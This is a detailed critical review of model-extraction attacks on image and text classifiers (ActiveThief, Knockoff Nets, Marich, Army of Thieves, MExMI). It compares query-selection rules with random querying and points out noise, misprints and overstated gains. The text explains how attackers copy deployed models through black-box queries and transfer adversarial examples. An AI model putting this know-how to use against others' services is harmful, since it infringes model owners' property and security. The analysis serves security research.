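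Uncertainty sampling and k-center also behave more alike when there are only two classes. K-center compares probability vectors here, and with two classes these all lie on a line from certainty about one class to certainty about the other. Repeatedly picking the farthest point spreads the queries roughly evenly along that line. If the substitute model is confident about most of the pool, k-center selects many more uncertain inputs than a random draw would. This probably explains why k-center and uncertainty sampling made similar gains on film reviews.

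### Does combining two rules help?

In their 2019 preprint, Pal and colleagues called DFAL followed by k-center an ensemble strategy. In the published paper, the combination had the highest agreement in eight of the 15 image settings, compared with five for k-center alone and two for DFAL alone. They took this as evidence for combining the two.

On average, the rule combining DFAL and k-center did no better than k-center alone. Both gained 1.82 points over random querying, and the combined rule beat k-center in only eight of 15 settings. It beat DFAL alone by an average of half a point. Since the combined rule also needs a DeepFool run on every image in the pool, an attacker with these three targets would have had little reason to prefer it to k-center.

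In their conference slides, Pal and colleagues presented only the results for 20,000 queries, the budget at which the combined rule had its largest average advantage. They reported relative gains for the combined rule of 1.82%, 2.92% and 6.04% on the three image tasks, which correspond to 1.75, 2.09 and 4.80 percentage points.

The rules also performed inconsistently when the attacker wanted to fool the target model. Pal and colleagues altered test images to mislead the copy and measured the share that the target misclassified. On MNIST, this share was 59.55% with DFAL and 49.77% with random querying. Random querying did best on CIFAR-10, and on GTSRB all the methods they compared were within half a percentage point of one another.

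### Noise

Each figure in the agreement table seems to come from a single run, since neither the paper nor its supplement reports repeats or error bars. Agreement fell in ten of the 96 steps from one budget to the next larger one, although one would expect it to rise. Most of these drops were well under a point, and the largest was four points, for random querying on IMDB.

The choice of test examples cannot explain that drop, because the IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, which keeps the standard error of an agreement figure below 0.3 points. The cause must be an unlucky draw of queries or a bad training run. The MR test set has only 1,066 examples, so the standard error there is about 1.2 points before any variation from training. That error matters less when two copies are compared on the same test set.

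A bad run of random querying distorts the comparison more than a bad run of one of the rules, because every rule's gain at that budget is measured against random querying. At 20,000 queries on IMDB, uncertainty sampling appears to gain 7.08 points and k-center 5.54. If random querying had scored midway between its results at 15,000 and 25,000 queries, those gains would have been 2.03 and 0.49. That change alone would lower the average gain on text from 1.89 to 1.55 points for uncertainty sampling and from 2.10 to 1.76 for k-center.

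Random querying can also benefit from luck. On CIFAR-10 at 25,000 queries, it beat every rule except DFAL. Its result, 75.33%, is about 1.2 points above the midpoint of its results at the neighbouring budgets, and all three losing rules would have slightly beaten that midpoint. DFAL's win at that budget is suspicious too, because its agreement jumped by 5.89 points from the previous budget and then slipped with another 5,000 queries. Errors of a point or two seem to be normal on CIFAR-10, and they are as large as the gains there.

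The GTSRB results are much more convincing because K-center's advantage was far steadier than on any other task: 3.17, 3.32, 4.10, 3.67 and 2.09 points at the five budgets.

Pal and colleagues trained the baseline copy, which used random queries, only once per budget. Rerunning the attack is the best remedy, and Oliynyk and colleagues have since tested a modified version of the attack against random querying on three CIFAR-10 classifiers.

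### From points to queries

The query saving is the fraction by which a selection rule reduces the number of queries random querying would need to reach the same agreement. On GTSRB, k-center reached 83.59% agreement with 20,000 queries. Random querying reached 82.14% with 25,000 and 83.84% with 30,000, so by linear interpolation it would need about 29,300 queries to reach 83.59%. The saving is 1 − 20,000/29,300, or 32%.

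On CIFAR-10, k-center reached 72.97% at the same budget. Random querying was still improving quickly at that point and would have matched it with about 22,000 queries, so k-center saved only 9% of the queries.

The table below gives the same calculation for k-center at the three smaller budgets. Each cell shows the number of random queries needed to match k-center, followed by the saving. At 25,000 and 30,000 queries, k-center usually scored higher than random querying did at any budget tested, so these data cannot set an upper limit on the saving there.

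| Target | K-center at 10,000 | K-center at 15,000 | K-center at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19,300 (48%) | 18,300 (18%) | 21,800 (8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,400 (4%) | 19,100 (22%) | 22,000 (9%) |
| GTSRB | 11,600 (14%) | 22,900 (35%) | 29,300 (32%) |
| MR | 11,900 (16%) | 24,800 (39%) | 28,100 (29%) |
| AG News | 11,200 (10%) | 14,400 (−5%) | over 30,000 (at least 33%) |

The median of these 15 savings is 18%. The same calculation for uncertainty sampling gives a median of 12%, and three of the 15 savings are negative.

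IMDB is omitted because its curve for random querying is too erratic. At 15,000 queries, k-center was only 0.17 points ahead of random querying, but the random curve then fell and did not reach k-center's 15,000-query level until about 23,500 queries. Comparing those two query counts would suggest that k-center needed 36% fewer queries, even though its lead at 15,000 was negligible.

The individual savings for the other tasks also need caution, since errors in agreement carry over to them. If k-center's agreement on GTSRB at 20,000 queries had been one point lower, the saving would have been 24%, and if it had been one point higher, random querying would not have caught up within 30,000 queries. The same one-point error on CIFAR-10 would move the saving from 9% to 4% or 14%. The results support a typical saving of between a tenth and a third, and give little reason to expect k-center to halve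 the number of queries an attacker needs.

### What the headline figures measure

Pal and colleagues report 61.52 to 98.18% agreement from querying only 10 to 30% of the pool, and they attribute this efficiency to active learning. Random querying at the same budgets gave 63.75 to 97.48% agreement.

The lower end of the published range, 61.52%, comes from the combined rule on CIFAR-10 at 10,000 queries, where random querying scored 2.23 points higher. The upper end comes from the same rule on MNIST at 30,000 queries, where random querying scored less than a point lower.

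Most of the economy comes from using part of the pool at all, however the attacker picks that part. The largest budget, 30,000 queries, amounts to a quarter of the image pool and about a third of the text pool:

| Target | Random, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.36 | 97.95 | 98.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.82 | 78.26 | 84.99 |
| GTSRB | 83.84 | 85.93 | 93.68 |
| MR | 82.36 | 83.96 | 86.21 |
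| IMDB | 79.23 | 82.90 | 86.38 |
| AG News | 84.20 | 85.96 | 90.07 |

On average, random querying reached 93% of the agreement that the whole pool gave, and k-center reached 95%. Random querying was six points short of the whole pool, and k-center closed a little under a third of that gap. This is a worthwhile improvement, but Pal and colleagues overstate it when they call the result with 30% of the pool comparable to the result with all of it. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, even the best rule was almost seven points short.

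The preprint's abstract has a similar problem. It reports that the framework improved agreement 4.70-fold on images and 2.11-fold on text with 30,000 queries, compared with querying random noise. Random querying from the same pools of real photographs and sentences would have improved it 4.47-fold and 1.94-fold, so nearly all of the improvement comes from using real data.

The whole-pool figure for CIFAR-10 is uncertain. It is 84.99% in the main results but 81.57% in the tests of different architectures, which also used the whole pool and included a matching pair of networks. The preprint's main results also give 81.57%, with the pool described as 100,000 images instead of 120,000.

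The validation images may explain part of the 3.42-point difference. If the earlier copy set aside 20,000 of its 100,000 images for validation, it trained on 80,000, while the later copy could train on all 100,000. Random querying improved by roughly four points per doubling between 30,000 and 120,000 queries, so the extra training images should add a little over one point. About two points remain unexplained.

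*Model Extraction and Active Learning* (Shukla, 2020), a thesis by a member of the ActiveThief team, makes this explanation even less likely. It reports both CIFAR-10 figures, but its two corresponding tables for the Fashion-MNIST clothing images both give 84.17%. A change in the validation split should have affected that task too. The two CIFAR-10 figures probably come from separate runs that differed in some unreported way, and the gap between them is larger than k-center's average gain on images.

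### More rounds

A selection rule should pick fewer near-duplicate queries when its batches are smaller. Pal and colleagues tested this at a budget of 10,000 queries by doubling the number of rounds to 20, which cut each batch from 700 queries to 350 and roughly doubled the training. For each task, they used the rule that had done best with ten rounds.

Agreement rose from 95.80% to 96.74% on MNIST, from 64.20% to 64.23% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 72.78% on GTSRB. The preprint also includes Fashion-MNIST, where agreement rose from 73.51% to 78.84%. Single runs are noisy, so only the Fashion-MNIST gain is clearly more than chance. This was not tested at larger budgets, where the batches are up to three times as big and duplicates should be a more serious problem.

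### The two tasks left out of the published paper

Two targets, Fashion-MNIST and QC (questions sorted into six types), appeared in the preprint but not in the 2020 paper. Both showed much larger gains over random querying than the six tasks that remained. On Fashion-MNIST, the average gain was 9.9 points for k-center, 7.7 for uncertainty sampling and 12.0 for the combined rule. With 10,000 queries, the combined rule reached 73.51% agreement, more than random querying reached with 30,000, so it saved at least two-thirds of the queries. On QC, k-center gained 7.4 points and uncertainty sampling 6.0, though the test set had only about 500 questions.

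Leaving these tasks out made active learning look worse. With Fashion-MNIST included, k-center's average gain on images would be 3.8 points instead of 1.8, and the combined rule's would be 4.4. Since one task out of four can double the average, an average over a few datasets is not a safe guide to an attacker's gain on a new one. Shukla likewise concludes that no single selection rule suits every dataset and budget.

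Shukla also tried the rules in ordinary active learning, with a pool of images from the task itself and their true labels. On CIFAR-10, k-center beat random selection by an average of 3.0 points of accuracy at 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 labels. In the extraction attack, its average gain in agreement at those budgets was 1.4 points. Its savings at 10,000 labels differed more, at about 46% in ordinary active learning and 4% in the attack. The two experiments used different networks as well as different pools, so the pool may not be the only cause of the differences.

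On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, k-center beat random selection by an average of only 0.7 points when the pool contained clothing images, compared with 9.9 points in the attack. The clothing-pool experiments used far smaller budgets, between 100 and 2,000 labels, so a direct comparison is risky. The difference is plausibly due to how well random selection covers the classes. A random sample from a clothing pool with ten equally common classes will contain plenty of each. A random sample from ImageNet may contain very few images that the target assigns to some of its classes, and k-center on probability vectors selects confident examples of the classes that are still scarce.

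## Knockoff Nets and sampling policies learned during the attack

Each rule in ActiveThief applies one fixed formula throughout the attack. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) instead lets the attacker learn which kinds of image to query from the target model's answers. This requires a pool of images sorted into categories, such as "goldfinch" or "pizza". The attacker starts by drawing from every category equally often and gradually shifts towards those that have earned the highest rewards.

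This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while spending money on them. Here the categories are the machines, and each play uses queries.

### How the policy learns

Every category *z* has a preference score *H*(*z*), which sets the probability of drawing it:

π(*z*) = exp(*H*(*z*)) / Σ exp(*H*(*z*′))

The sum runs over all the categories on offer. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

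1. The attacker draws a category according to these probabilities.
2. The attacker sends the target model four images from that category.
3. The target model returns a soft label for each image, from which the attacker calculates a reward *r*.
4. The attacker updates the preference scores.
5. The attacker briefly trains the substitute model on the new answers.

When the budget runs out, the attacker retrains the substitute model from scratch on all the answers. A budget of 60,000 queries takes 15,000 steps, compared with ten rounds in ActiveThief. Each step takes little compute because the attacker never runs the substitute model over the whole pool, but the attacker has to wait for the previous four answers before making each choice.

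Let *r̄* be the average reward over the last 25 steps, and let α be 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn the category. The update in step 4 is

*H*(*z*) ← *H*(*z*) + α(*r* − *r̄*)(1 − π(*z*)) for the category drawn

*H*(*z*′) ← *H*(*z*′) − α(*r* − *r̄*)π(*z*′) for every other category

A reward above the recent average makes the category more likely next time, and a reward below it makes the category less likely.

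Orekondy and colleagues print a plus sign in the second line. This is almost certainly a misprint, because they say they use the gradient bandit algorithm, whose textbook version has a minus sign there. With only two categories, the printed rule would change both scores by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the attacker would never learn anything. With three equally likely categories, α = 1 and a reward 0.5 above average, the correct rule raises the drawn category's probability from 33% to 45%, while the printed rule raises it to 37%. Shafran and colleagues note that the adaptive policy has no official implementation, so no released code shows which sign the experiments used.

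Orekondy and colleagues also arrange the categories in a tree, with ImageNet's 1,000 categories under 30 broader groups. The attacker draws a group and then a category within it, and the reward updates the scores at both levels. The starting scores make every category at the bottom of the tree equally likely.

### Three rewards

The reward can combine up to three measures. Let *y* be the target model's soft label for an image, *ŷ* the substitute model's prediction and *ȳ* the average of the target model's recent answers. Then

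certainty = *y*_max − *y*_next

diversity = Σₖ max(0, *y*ₖ − *ȳ*ₖ)

loss = −Σₖ *y*ₖ ln *ŷ*ₖ

Certainty is high when the target model clearly favours one class. Diversity is high when the target model gives some class more probability than usual, which discourages the attacker from drawing one category repeatedly. Loss is high when the substitute model fails to predict the target model's answer. The attacker combines the three by rescaling each to between 0 and 1, subtracting its recent average and adding the results.

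Suppose the target model gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its recent answers average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the substitute model predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Before rescaling, certainty is 0.5, diversity is 0.2 and loss is 0.99.

The certainty reward has the same formula as the margin score in uncertainty sampling, but it uses the target model's probabilities instead of the substitute model's, and the attacker looks for high values instead of low ones. Most of a large pool may be unrelated to the target model's task, so Orekondy and colleagues treat a confident answer as a sign that the image resembles the target model's training data. Uncertainty sampling ignores relevance and selects images only for gaps in what the substitute model has learned. The two approaches can still favour the same image, as in the example, where the target model's answer is fairly confident and the substitute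 model has a margin of zero.

The attacker can compute the substitute model's margin without querying the target, but learns the target model's margin only from its response to a query. The attacker therefore can't use the certainty reward to choose individual images, only to choose which category to sample from again. The reward also requires at least the target's two highest probabilities, so it doesn't work if the target returns only hard labels.

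### Accuracy after 60,000 queries

Orekondy and colleagues attacked four image classifiers, trained on Caltech256 (256 kinds of everyday object), CUBS200 (200 bird species), Indoor67 (67 types of indoor scene) and Diabetic5 (eye scans graded for diabetic damage on a five-point scale). The targets returned soft labels. Both the targets and the copies were ResNet-34 networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

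In the closed-world tests, the pool contained the target model's own training images. It combined the training sets of all four targets with ImageNet and OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr, for a total of 2.2 million images in 2,129 categories. In the open-world tests, the pool was either ImageNet or OpenImages alone. The table gives the copies' accuracy, in percent, on the target's test set:

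| Pool | Querying | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | Random | 76.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| | Adaptive | 82.7 | 74.7 | 76.3 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet | Random | 75.4 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 47.7 |
| | Adaptive | 76.2 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 44.6 |
| OpenImages | Random | 73.6 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 47.0 |
| | Adaptive | 74.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 47.7 |
| Target model itself | – | 78.8 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 58.1 |

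In the closed world, the adaptive policy gained 6.1, 6.4 and 8.0 points on the first three targets and lost 0.6 on Diabetic5. In the open world, the changes ranged from −3.1 to +4.5 points and averaged +1.1 over the eight settings, or +1.9 without Diabetic5. These averages are similar to k-center's average gain of 1.8 points on images in ActiveThief, although that gain was in agreement rather than accuracy.

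In Orekondy and colleagues' table, random querying did better than the adaptive policy on Diabetic5 with two of the three pools, which contradicts their claim that the adaptive policy improved performance consistently for every target model. The table has no error bars, and the Diabetic5 test set has only 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points. None of the three differences on that target is clearly more than chance, and neither is the 0.3-point gain on Indoor67 with OpenImages.

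Knockoff Nets reports two query savings from its adaptive policy, both for the bird classifier. In the closed world, the policy reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries, 83% fewer than the 60,000 that random querying needed. With OpenImages as the pool, it reached 57% accuracy 1.5 times as fast as random querying, using a third fewer queries. The paper describes the other open-world improvements as marginal.

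### Finding the target's own training images

The 83% saving mostly measures how quickly the attacker finds the target model's training data in a huge pool. The closed-world pool contains about 6,000 bird photographs from the CUBS200 training set, so 60,000 random queries would include fewer than 200 of them. Querying only the full set of training photographs gave a copy with 70.3% accuracy, not far above what the adaptive policy achieved with 10,000 queries.

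The adaptive policy also starts with an advantage that doesn't come from learning. Random querying draws every image with equal probability, whereas the adaptive policy begins by drawing every category with equal probability. The 200 bird species make up 9.4% of the categories but only about 0.3% of the images, so before receiving any reward, the policy queries images of these species roughly 30 times as often as random querying does. A fairer control would draw categories uniformly and ignore the rewards, but the no-reward baseline in Knockoff Nets is ordinary random querying.

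The policy did learn something, though. Orekondy and colleagues tracked its preferences over time and found that it had used up the bird photographs after about 2,000 steps, or 8,000 queries. Drawing categories uniformly would have produced only about 750 of them by then. The policy then moved on to related images from other collections, such as ostriches. The head start also doesn't predict which target gained the most. Indoor67 had a larger gain than Caltech256, although its head start was about fivefold and Caltech256's was 11-fold.

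ImageNet has roughly the same number of images in each category, so the head start almost disappears there. With ImageNet as the pool, the gains are 0.8 points on Caltech256, 1.7 on CUBS200 and 3.4 on Indoor67. These figures are a better guide to how much the learned preferences help an attacker who does not have the target's training data.

### Why the policy failed on eye scans

The target model for Diabetic5 gave confident answers to all images, including those unrelated to eyes. The certainty reward was therefore about equally high whatever the attacker queried, and Orekondy and colleagues found little to no improvement over random querying with any of their rewards. In the closed world, the 30 categories the policy learned to sample most often included snails, fire hydrants and porcupines, but no eye scans.

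The policy also started at a disadvantage here. The five grades of eye scan make up 0.2% of the categories but about 1.5% of the images, so the policy began by querying eye scans about a seventh as often as random querying did. A useful reward signal could have corrected this.

Diabetic5 shows the main weakness of the certainty reward, which works only if the target model is less confident about irrelevant images. The attacker can't control that, but might notice the problem early, since a few dozen queries are enough to show that the model is equally confident about snails and porcupines.

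### Testing the rewards and the category tree

Orekondy and colleagues also compared different rewards. In the closed world, every reward beat random querying on the first three targets, and certainty alone did best. Adding diversity and loss made the results slightly worse, because these rewards encouraged the attacker to explore other categories after finding the right ones. In the open world, all the rewards gave little or no improvement, and the largest improvement was on CUBS200 with all three rewards combined.

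Knockoff Nets also tried rewarding uncertainty, which did worse than the other rewards in the closed world. The paper explains that uncertain images tend to be irrelevant. Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness, but this experiment does not test it as Pal and colleagues ran it, because a reward only changes how often the attacker returns to a whole category.

The main results use certainty alone in the closed world and all three rewards in the open world, because those choices performed best. These results somewhat overstate how well the adaptive policy would work in practice, since an attacker has no test images with which to compare rewards. Using all three rewards is safer for an attacker who doesn't know whether the pool contains the target's data. In tests where only some of the target's classes appeared in the pool, certainty alone sometimes lost accuracy, and adding the other two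 rewards recovered it.

In the closed world, the attacker did better on all the targets with the category tree than without it, and needed half as many queries to reach 50% accuracy on CUBS200. Without the tree, the attacker has to learn a separate score for each of the 2,129 categories, but 10,000 queries allow only 2,500 steps, barely more than one per category. With the tree, every reward also updates the score of a larger branch.

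But the first level of that tree divided the pool by source dataset, and one of the six branches was the target's own training set. The attacker only had to learn which branch to follow to find the most useful images. Real pools are unlikely to contain the target's training data as a separate group.

### The cost of an annotated pool

The rules in ActiveThief need only unlabelled images, whereas the adaptive policy needs a category for every image in the pool. The attacker can download a labelled collection such as ImageNet at no extra cost, and its categories do not have to match the target model's classes. However, the attacker can use only pools that somebody has already sorted into useful categories.

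This restriction mattered when Orekondy and colleagues attacked a face-analysis service, their only commercial target. They used random querying because their face images had no relevant category labels. The copies still reached 76 to 82% of the service's accuracy with 30 dollars' worth of queries. They quote prices of one to two dollars per 1,000 queries for such services, so even the closed-world saving of 50,000 queries would have been worth only 50 to 100 dollars.

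Knockoff Nets suggests that an attacker could create the categories automatically by clustering similar images. This would remove most of the labeling work, but the paper's experiments all used existing category labels. Clusters might work about as well if they separate relevant images from irrelevant ones, which is all the policy needs.

### Later use

Later researchers have often used Knockoff Nets without its learned policy. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attack simply as sampling a subset of ImageNet, querying the target with it and training a pretrained network on the answers. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), which proposes a defence against model stealing, sends the queries in random order and avoids adaptive strategies because they produce unusual patterns over time. It describes this simpler version's performance as state-of-the-art.

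Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, also reran the random version. With 10,000 queries from the Caltech256 images, a copy that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, against 78.4% for the target. The same network starting from random weights reached 20.1%. That 58-point difference is far larger than any gain from the adaptive policy, and Knockoff Nets compared adaptive and random querying only on pretrained copies.

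Zhang and colleagues then built a different attack based on reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods that includes bandits. Their attacker has almost no pool. At each step, a controller chooses a set of class probabilities to aim for. The attacker alters a random image, or plain noise, until the substitute model's prediction moves towards those probabilities, then sends the result to the target model. The reward is higher when the classes are evenly spread and when the substitute predicts the target's answers badly, but it has no certainty term.

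They tested this on a Fashion-MNIST classifier with 10,000 queries. Starting from noise, the learned controller reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for a controller that chose randomly. Starting from 20 real clothing images, the accuracies were 75.2% and 72.7%, each with a spread of about two points, so this gain is uncertain. These results suggest that learning can help an attacker who makes up queries. They provide little evidence about choosing queries from a pool, and Zhang and colleagues left Knockoff Nets out of the comparison because it was not designed for attackers with so little data.

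Shafran and colleagues ran the closest later test of the original policy. They rebuilt it from the published description, leaving out the category tree, and ran it alongside random querying on Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67. They report performance similar to the original. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that the tree helps, because their extra queries came from ImageNet alone, so there was no separate branch of target data to find. They conclude overall that the attacker's access to data from the target's own domain matters much more than the policy for choosing queries. The closed-world results in Knockoff Nets fit this conclusion well, since the policy helped most when it could lead the attacker to such data.

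The adaptive policy is still in use. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) ran it with the loss reward in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, using the implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing attacks. They studied whether copies that agree closely with a target also behave alike in other respects, and did not compare adaptive with random querying. On three tasks using census data, the copies agreed with the target on more than 91% of test cases.

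In any case, their set-up could not have shown that the policy saves queries, because they balanced the pool before the attack using the classes that the target model predicted. An outside attacker would have to query the target on the pool to learn those classes, and would then already have the answers to the queries that the policy is supposed to save.

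## Later selection methods tested against random querying

Most attacks that followed ActiveThief change more than the score used to select queries. They apply several filters in sequence, use a group of substitute models to select queries jointly, or clean the pool before drawing from it. Many also change how the substitute model is trained, so part of their advantage over random querying may come from training rather than query selection.

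### Filters in sequence

Uncertainty sampling starts from a score. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, start from a goal, which is that the substitute model should match the distribution of the target model's predictions. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical and is otherwise positive. To shrink it, the attacker is supposed to maximise

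F = H(*f̂*) − E[ℓ(*f*, *f̂*)]

Here H is the entropy of the substitute model's predictions, ℓ is its loss against the target model's answers, and E is the average over the queries. Karmakar and Basu present −F as an upper bound on the smallest divergence the substitute model can reach.

The bound fails in a simple case. If a target model with two classes is certain of class 1 and a substitute model gives that class a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.357 and the substitute's entropy is 0.611. The "upper bound" is then −0.254, but a divergence cannot be negative. The proof assumes that the substitute model's predictions never have more entropy than the target model's, and a confident target model breaks that assumption. The loss also enters F with a minus sign, so maximising F favours queries on which the two models already match, whereas Karmakar and Basu say they want the queries with the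 largest mismatch. The case for Marich therefore rests on its experiments.

The algorithm begins with a random seed set. In each round it then applies three filters:

1. The attacker takes the *B* unqueried inputs with the highest entropy, exactly as in uncertainty sampling.
2. For each of these, the attacker computes how the entropy changes as the input changes. The attacker groups these gradients into as many clusters as there are classes and keeps the 80% of inputs closest to the cluster centres.
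3. The attacker looks up the earlier queries on which the substitute model still has the highest loss, and keeps the 80% of the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

Of every 100 high-entropy inputs, 64 reach the target model. The third filter has to use earlier queries because the attacker does not yet know the target model's answers to new ones.

Karmakar and Basu say the second filter makes the batch diverse, but the printed formula adds up an input's squared distances to all the centres. Minimising that sum selects the inputs nearest to the average of the centres, so the filter discards the 20% with the most unusual gradients. If the code follows the formula, this step is more like an outlier filter than a diversity rule. That might help, since outliers often spoil uncertainty sampling.

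Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random querying, entropy, least confidence, margin and k-center. They gave each method the same number of queries and ran it ten times. All the target models returned hard labels. The table gives the copies' mean percentage accuracy on the image tasks. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters, and the linear classifier is logistic regression.

| Target → substitute | Pool | Random | Entropy | K-center | Marich |
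|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear → linear | EMNIST | 46.91 | 49.37 | 47.62 | 73.98 |
| MNIST, linear → linear | CIFAR-10 | 69.18 | 79.09 | 56.26 | 81.06 |
| MNIST, convolutional → convolutional | EMNIST | 82.52 | 83.90 | 84.94 | 86.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet → small convolutional | ImageNet | 40.66 | 40.11 | 37.21 | 56.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet → pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 70.49 | 69.92 | 70.67 | 71.65 |

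Marich came first in all five settings, but its lead varied widely, from 1.2 to 27.1 points over random querying and from 1.0 to 21.4 points over the best of its five rivals. Of the older rules, entropy beat random querying by more than three points in only one setting, and k-center did so in none. Marich's agreement with the target model varied similarly, from about level with the other rules to roughly 30% higher.

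The entropy column also serves as an ablation, since entropy sampling is Marich's first filter on its own. The other two filters appear to add between 1.7 and 24.6 points. Selection alone can't easily explain a gain of 24.6 points. If both rules start from the same substitute model, Marich's 64 inputs and the 64 with the highest entropy come from the same 100, so they share at least 28. Other differences may have contributed. Karmakar and Basu let Marich's batches grow from round to round, and they searched for the best seed-set and batch sizes separately for each experiment, which an attacker without test images could not do. They compared the three filters only on running time, so the effect of removing the second or the third is unknown.

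Some of the figures also conflict. The main text gives 86.83% for the linear classifier attacked with CIFAR-10 images, but the tables give 81.06%. The 86.83% figure is for the convolutional network. For that network, one table lists 6,317 queries and another lists 1,863. Comparisons within each row should still hold, but a query saving calculated from these numbers would be unreliable.

### Several substitute models choosing together

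A single substitute model's uncertainty about an image may reflect the model's own quirks. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by training five different networks on the same answers and scoring the pool with all five. They tested a consensus rule, which takes the entropy of the average of the five probability vectors, and a voting rule, which counts each model's top class as a vote and takes the entropy of the votes.

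The consensus and voting rules can rank images differently. If all five models give an image the probabilities (0.55, 0.45), the average has an entropy of 0.688, close to the maximum for two classes, but the vote is unanimous and has an entropy of zero. If three models are 99% sure that a second image belongs to the first class and two are 99% sure that it belongs to the second, the average has an entropy of 0.674 and the vote 0.673. The consensus rule therefore ranks the first image higher, while the voting rule ranks the second higher. Five voters can produce only seven different vote entropies, so a very large number of images in a pool of 1.2 million must tie.

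The attacker drew queries from ImageNet and had a budget of 30,000, using 3,000 for validation and the rest in ten batches of 2,700. The target models were ResNet-34s that returned hard labels. The copy was an ensemble of five substitute models, all pretrained on ImageNet, that answered by majority vote. The random, entropy and k-center baselines each used a single ResNet-34. The table shows agreement in percent, and the last column gives the best agreement recorded for the ensemble's ResNet-34 member.

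| Target | Random | Entropy | K-center | Ensemble, consensus | Ensemble, voting | Its ResNet-34 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88 | 75.26 | 75.71 | 82.97 | 83.82 | 75.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.78 | 40.80 | 42.77 | 49.90 | 47.95 | 44.36 |
| Caltech256 | 61.17 | 56.28 | 61.19 | 64.92 | 66.10 | 61.93 |
| CUBS200 | 36.90 | 32.05 | 37.68 | 41.68 | 36.46 | 39.16 |

The consensus ensemble beat random querying by 3.8 to 7.1 points, or 5.4 on average, but this compares five networks with one. The ensemble's ResNet-34, which learned from the same chosen images as the other four members, scored between 1.6 points worse and 2.3 points better than a ResNet-34 trained on random images. Its average gain was 0.8 points, about a seventh of the ensemble's. Even this figure is biased in the member's favor, because it compares the member's best result with an ordinary one for random querying.

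This is not a perfect ablation either, since images that suit the group may not suit the ResNet-34. Jindal and colleagues use the same point to explain why some members lost accuracy as queries were added. A clean test would train the same five networks on 30,000 random images, but they did not report one, and they mention no repeated runs.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of queries. EfficientNet-B2, the strongest ensemble member on ImageNet classification, reached 87.12% agreement on CIFAR-10 by itself, higher than the whole ensemble and ten points above random querying with a ResNet-34. An attacker could get at least part of that improvement by training a better network on random images.

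One comparison in the paper keeps the ensemble and changes the selection method. Adding k-center to the consensus rule raised agreement to 69.65% on Caltech256 and 50.17% on CUBS200, gains of roughly five and eight points, but made little difference on the two CIFAR tasks. K-center on its own had barely beaten random querying on any of these targets. Adding it probably helps with 256 or 200 classes because a batch of uncertain images can easily be concentrated in a few of them, and k-center spreads the batch out. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that selection itself matters, but each result comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

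Jindal and colleagues also report that 97.64% of the altered images that fooled their ResNet-34 copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier also fooled the target, while the figure for ActiveThief's entropy rule was 63.56%. They took the figures for competing methods from another paper and give none for random querying, so this result cannot show that their method outperforms it.

### What pretrained weights leave for selection to do

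The last two rows of the Marich table describe attacks on the same target with the same pool and the same number of queries (8,429). Marich beat random querying by 15.5 points when the substitute model was a small convolutional network, but by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, when it was a pretrained ResNet-18. Switching from the small network to the ResNet-18 improved random querying by 29.8 points, nearly twice Marich's lead on the small network.

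Karmakar and Basu changed the architecture and the learning rate along with the starting weights, so the weights may not explain the whole effect. But the baselines in Army of Thieves also suggest that starting weights matter. A pretrained ResNet-34 did worse with entropy sampling than with random querying on all four targets, by 3.3 points on average, and k-center matched random querying. In ActiveThief, where the networks were trained from scratch, k-center beat random querying by 1.8 points on images.

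A plausible explanation is that a network already trained to tell ImageNet photographs apart needs queries mainly to learn which label the target model gives each kind of picture, and a random sample includes many kinds. Entropy sampling may also suffer from the size of the pool. Taking 2,700 images out of 1.2 million means querying the most uncertain 0.2%, which in a large web collection probably includes the strangest pictures.

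The pretrained rows are the relevant ones for anyone attacking an image classifier now, since pretrained weights are free to download. Those rows suggest a gain of about one point.

### Labels that cost no query

Army of Thieves adds a second stage after the query budget runs out. The attacker runs the ensemble on every unqueried image and a mirrored copy of it. If the predictions are stable under mirroring and all five models predict the same class with at least 90% confidence, the attacker uses that class as the image's label. The ensemble then trains on strongly distorted versions of these images, at most 100 per class, alongside the real answers.

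Semi-supervised training did not improve agreement on average. Across the two ensemble rules and four targets, the change ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 2.9, with a mean of −0.2. Agreement rose on both CIFAR tasks and fell on Caltech256 with either rule. Jindal and colleagues blame class imbalance. They argue that the images that pass the test belong mostly to classes the ensemble already classifies well, so the extra training reinforces those classes at the expense of the rest. Jagielski and colleagues had gained far more from semi-supervised training, but their unlabelled images came from the target model's own task.

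Membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data, offers another way to use unqueried inputs. In *MExMI*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues build it into the query loop at three points. First, the attacker sorts the queried inputs into likely members and likely non-members of the target model's training set and weights the two groups differently in training. Next, the attacker uses membership inference to screen the remaining pool before an ordinary selection rule, such as uncertainty sampling, k-center or DFAL, picks from what is left. After the last query, the same screening supplies inputs for a round of semi-supervised training.

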